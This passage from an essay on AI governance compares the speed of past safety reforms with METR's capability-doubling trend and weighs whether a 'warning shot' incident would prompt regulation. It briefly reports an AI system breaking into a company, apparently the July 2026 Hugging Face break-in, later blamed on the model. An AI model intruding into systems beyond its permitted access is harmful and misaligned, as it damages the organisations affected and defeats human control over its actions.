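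| Change | Time taken | Doublings at 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the Thresher to the navy's new submarine safety system | Under 2 months | Less than 1 |
| Three Mile Island to the founding of INPO | About 9 months | 2 or 3 |
| Biologists' letter on recombinant DNA to the NIH guidelines | 23 months | 6 |
| First anaesthesia incident study to the national standard | 8 years | 27 |
| DuPont's Louisville explosion to its full process safety guideline | 14 years | 47 |
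| ICI's phenol plant study to the American process safety rule | Almost 30 years | More than 90 |

This compares speeds and is not a forecast. Twenty-seven doublings would multiply the length of a task by more than 100 million. The best public models had reached 27 hours on METR's new tasks, so 27 doublings from there would give a task that takes one person more than a million years of work, well beyond anything METR could measure.

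The trend may also change. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, put growth at about ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure showed no sign of one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Deciding whether a model is safe is probably one of those tasks, so AI's help with safety could lag behind its other abilities.

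The fastest changes in the table happened where somebody could impose them or where every company felt threatened at once. The navy could give orders to its own shipyards, and NIH paid for most of the research it regulated. Anaesthetists, by contrast, had to change habits in thousands of hospitals. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so a government with the necessary powers could probably change their practices much faster than the anaesthetists changed theirs.

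Rules are easier to change quickly than habits. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* describes an American hospital programme that reported cutting serious safety events to zero over nine years, or 30 doublings. Its author doubted the figures but later used the programme as a rough guide to the minimum time a culture change takes.

Slow lawmaking causes a similar problem. Amodei at first favoured transparency laws, which would give politicians the evidence to write stricter laws later. *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, published in Transformer, objected that he also expected powerful AI within one or two years, which left little time to pass the stricter laws. By November 2026 he was asking for the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

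In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan agree that AI will keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects on society will come more slowly, because they depend on how fast people and organisations adapt. A hospital needs time to change its procedures, however capable the software is. The three writers call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

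If they are right, the hospitals, banks and power companies that use AI may have years to develop good habits. That time would help less in preventing accidents inside AI companies, where researchers use the newest models first. Resilience also helps only when people can recover from the harm.

### Whether a warning without deaths would be enough

People who worry about AI often hope for a "warning shot", an event frightening enough to change behaviour but limited enough to survive. The executive Stuart Russell quoted expected that governments would not act without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The nuclear operators' response to Three Mile Island is the best evidence against that view, and American airlines also learned from near misses when the danger was obvious.

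The atomic bomb is a less hopeful precedent, even though it killed people on an enormous scale. Hatz describes a period between 1944 and 1951 when leading figures seriously considered placing nuclear technology under international control. The bombing made such radical ideas respectable for a few years, but the United States and the Soviet Union still didn't trust each other. When the United States presented a proposal, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

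Disagreement about AI could further weaken the warning from an incident. Nobody disputes that something has gone badly wrong when a reactor melts, but when an AI system breaks into a company, one person may blame a dangerous model and another a badly configured network. Within about two months, Anthropic moved from blaming the network's configuration towards blaming the model.

A warning is more useful to people who already know what they want to change. Anaesthetists already had Cooper's studies to act on when *20/20* frightened them in 1982. When the Hugging Face break-in became public in July 2026, the detailed plan for outside audits was six months old, but no government required such audits.
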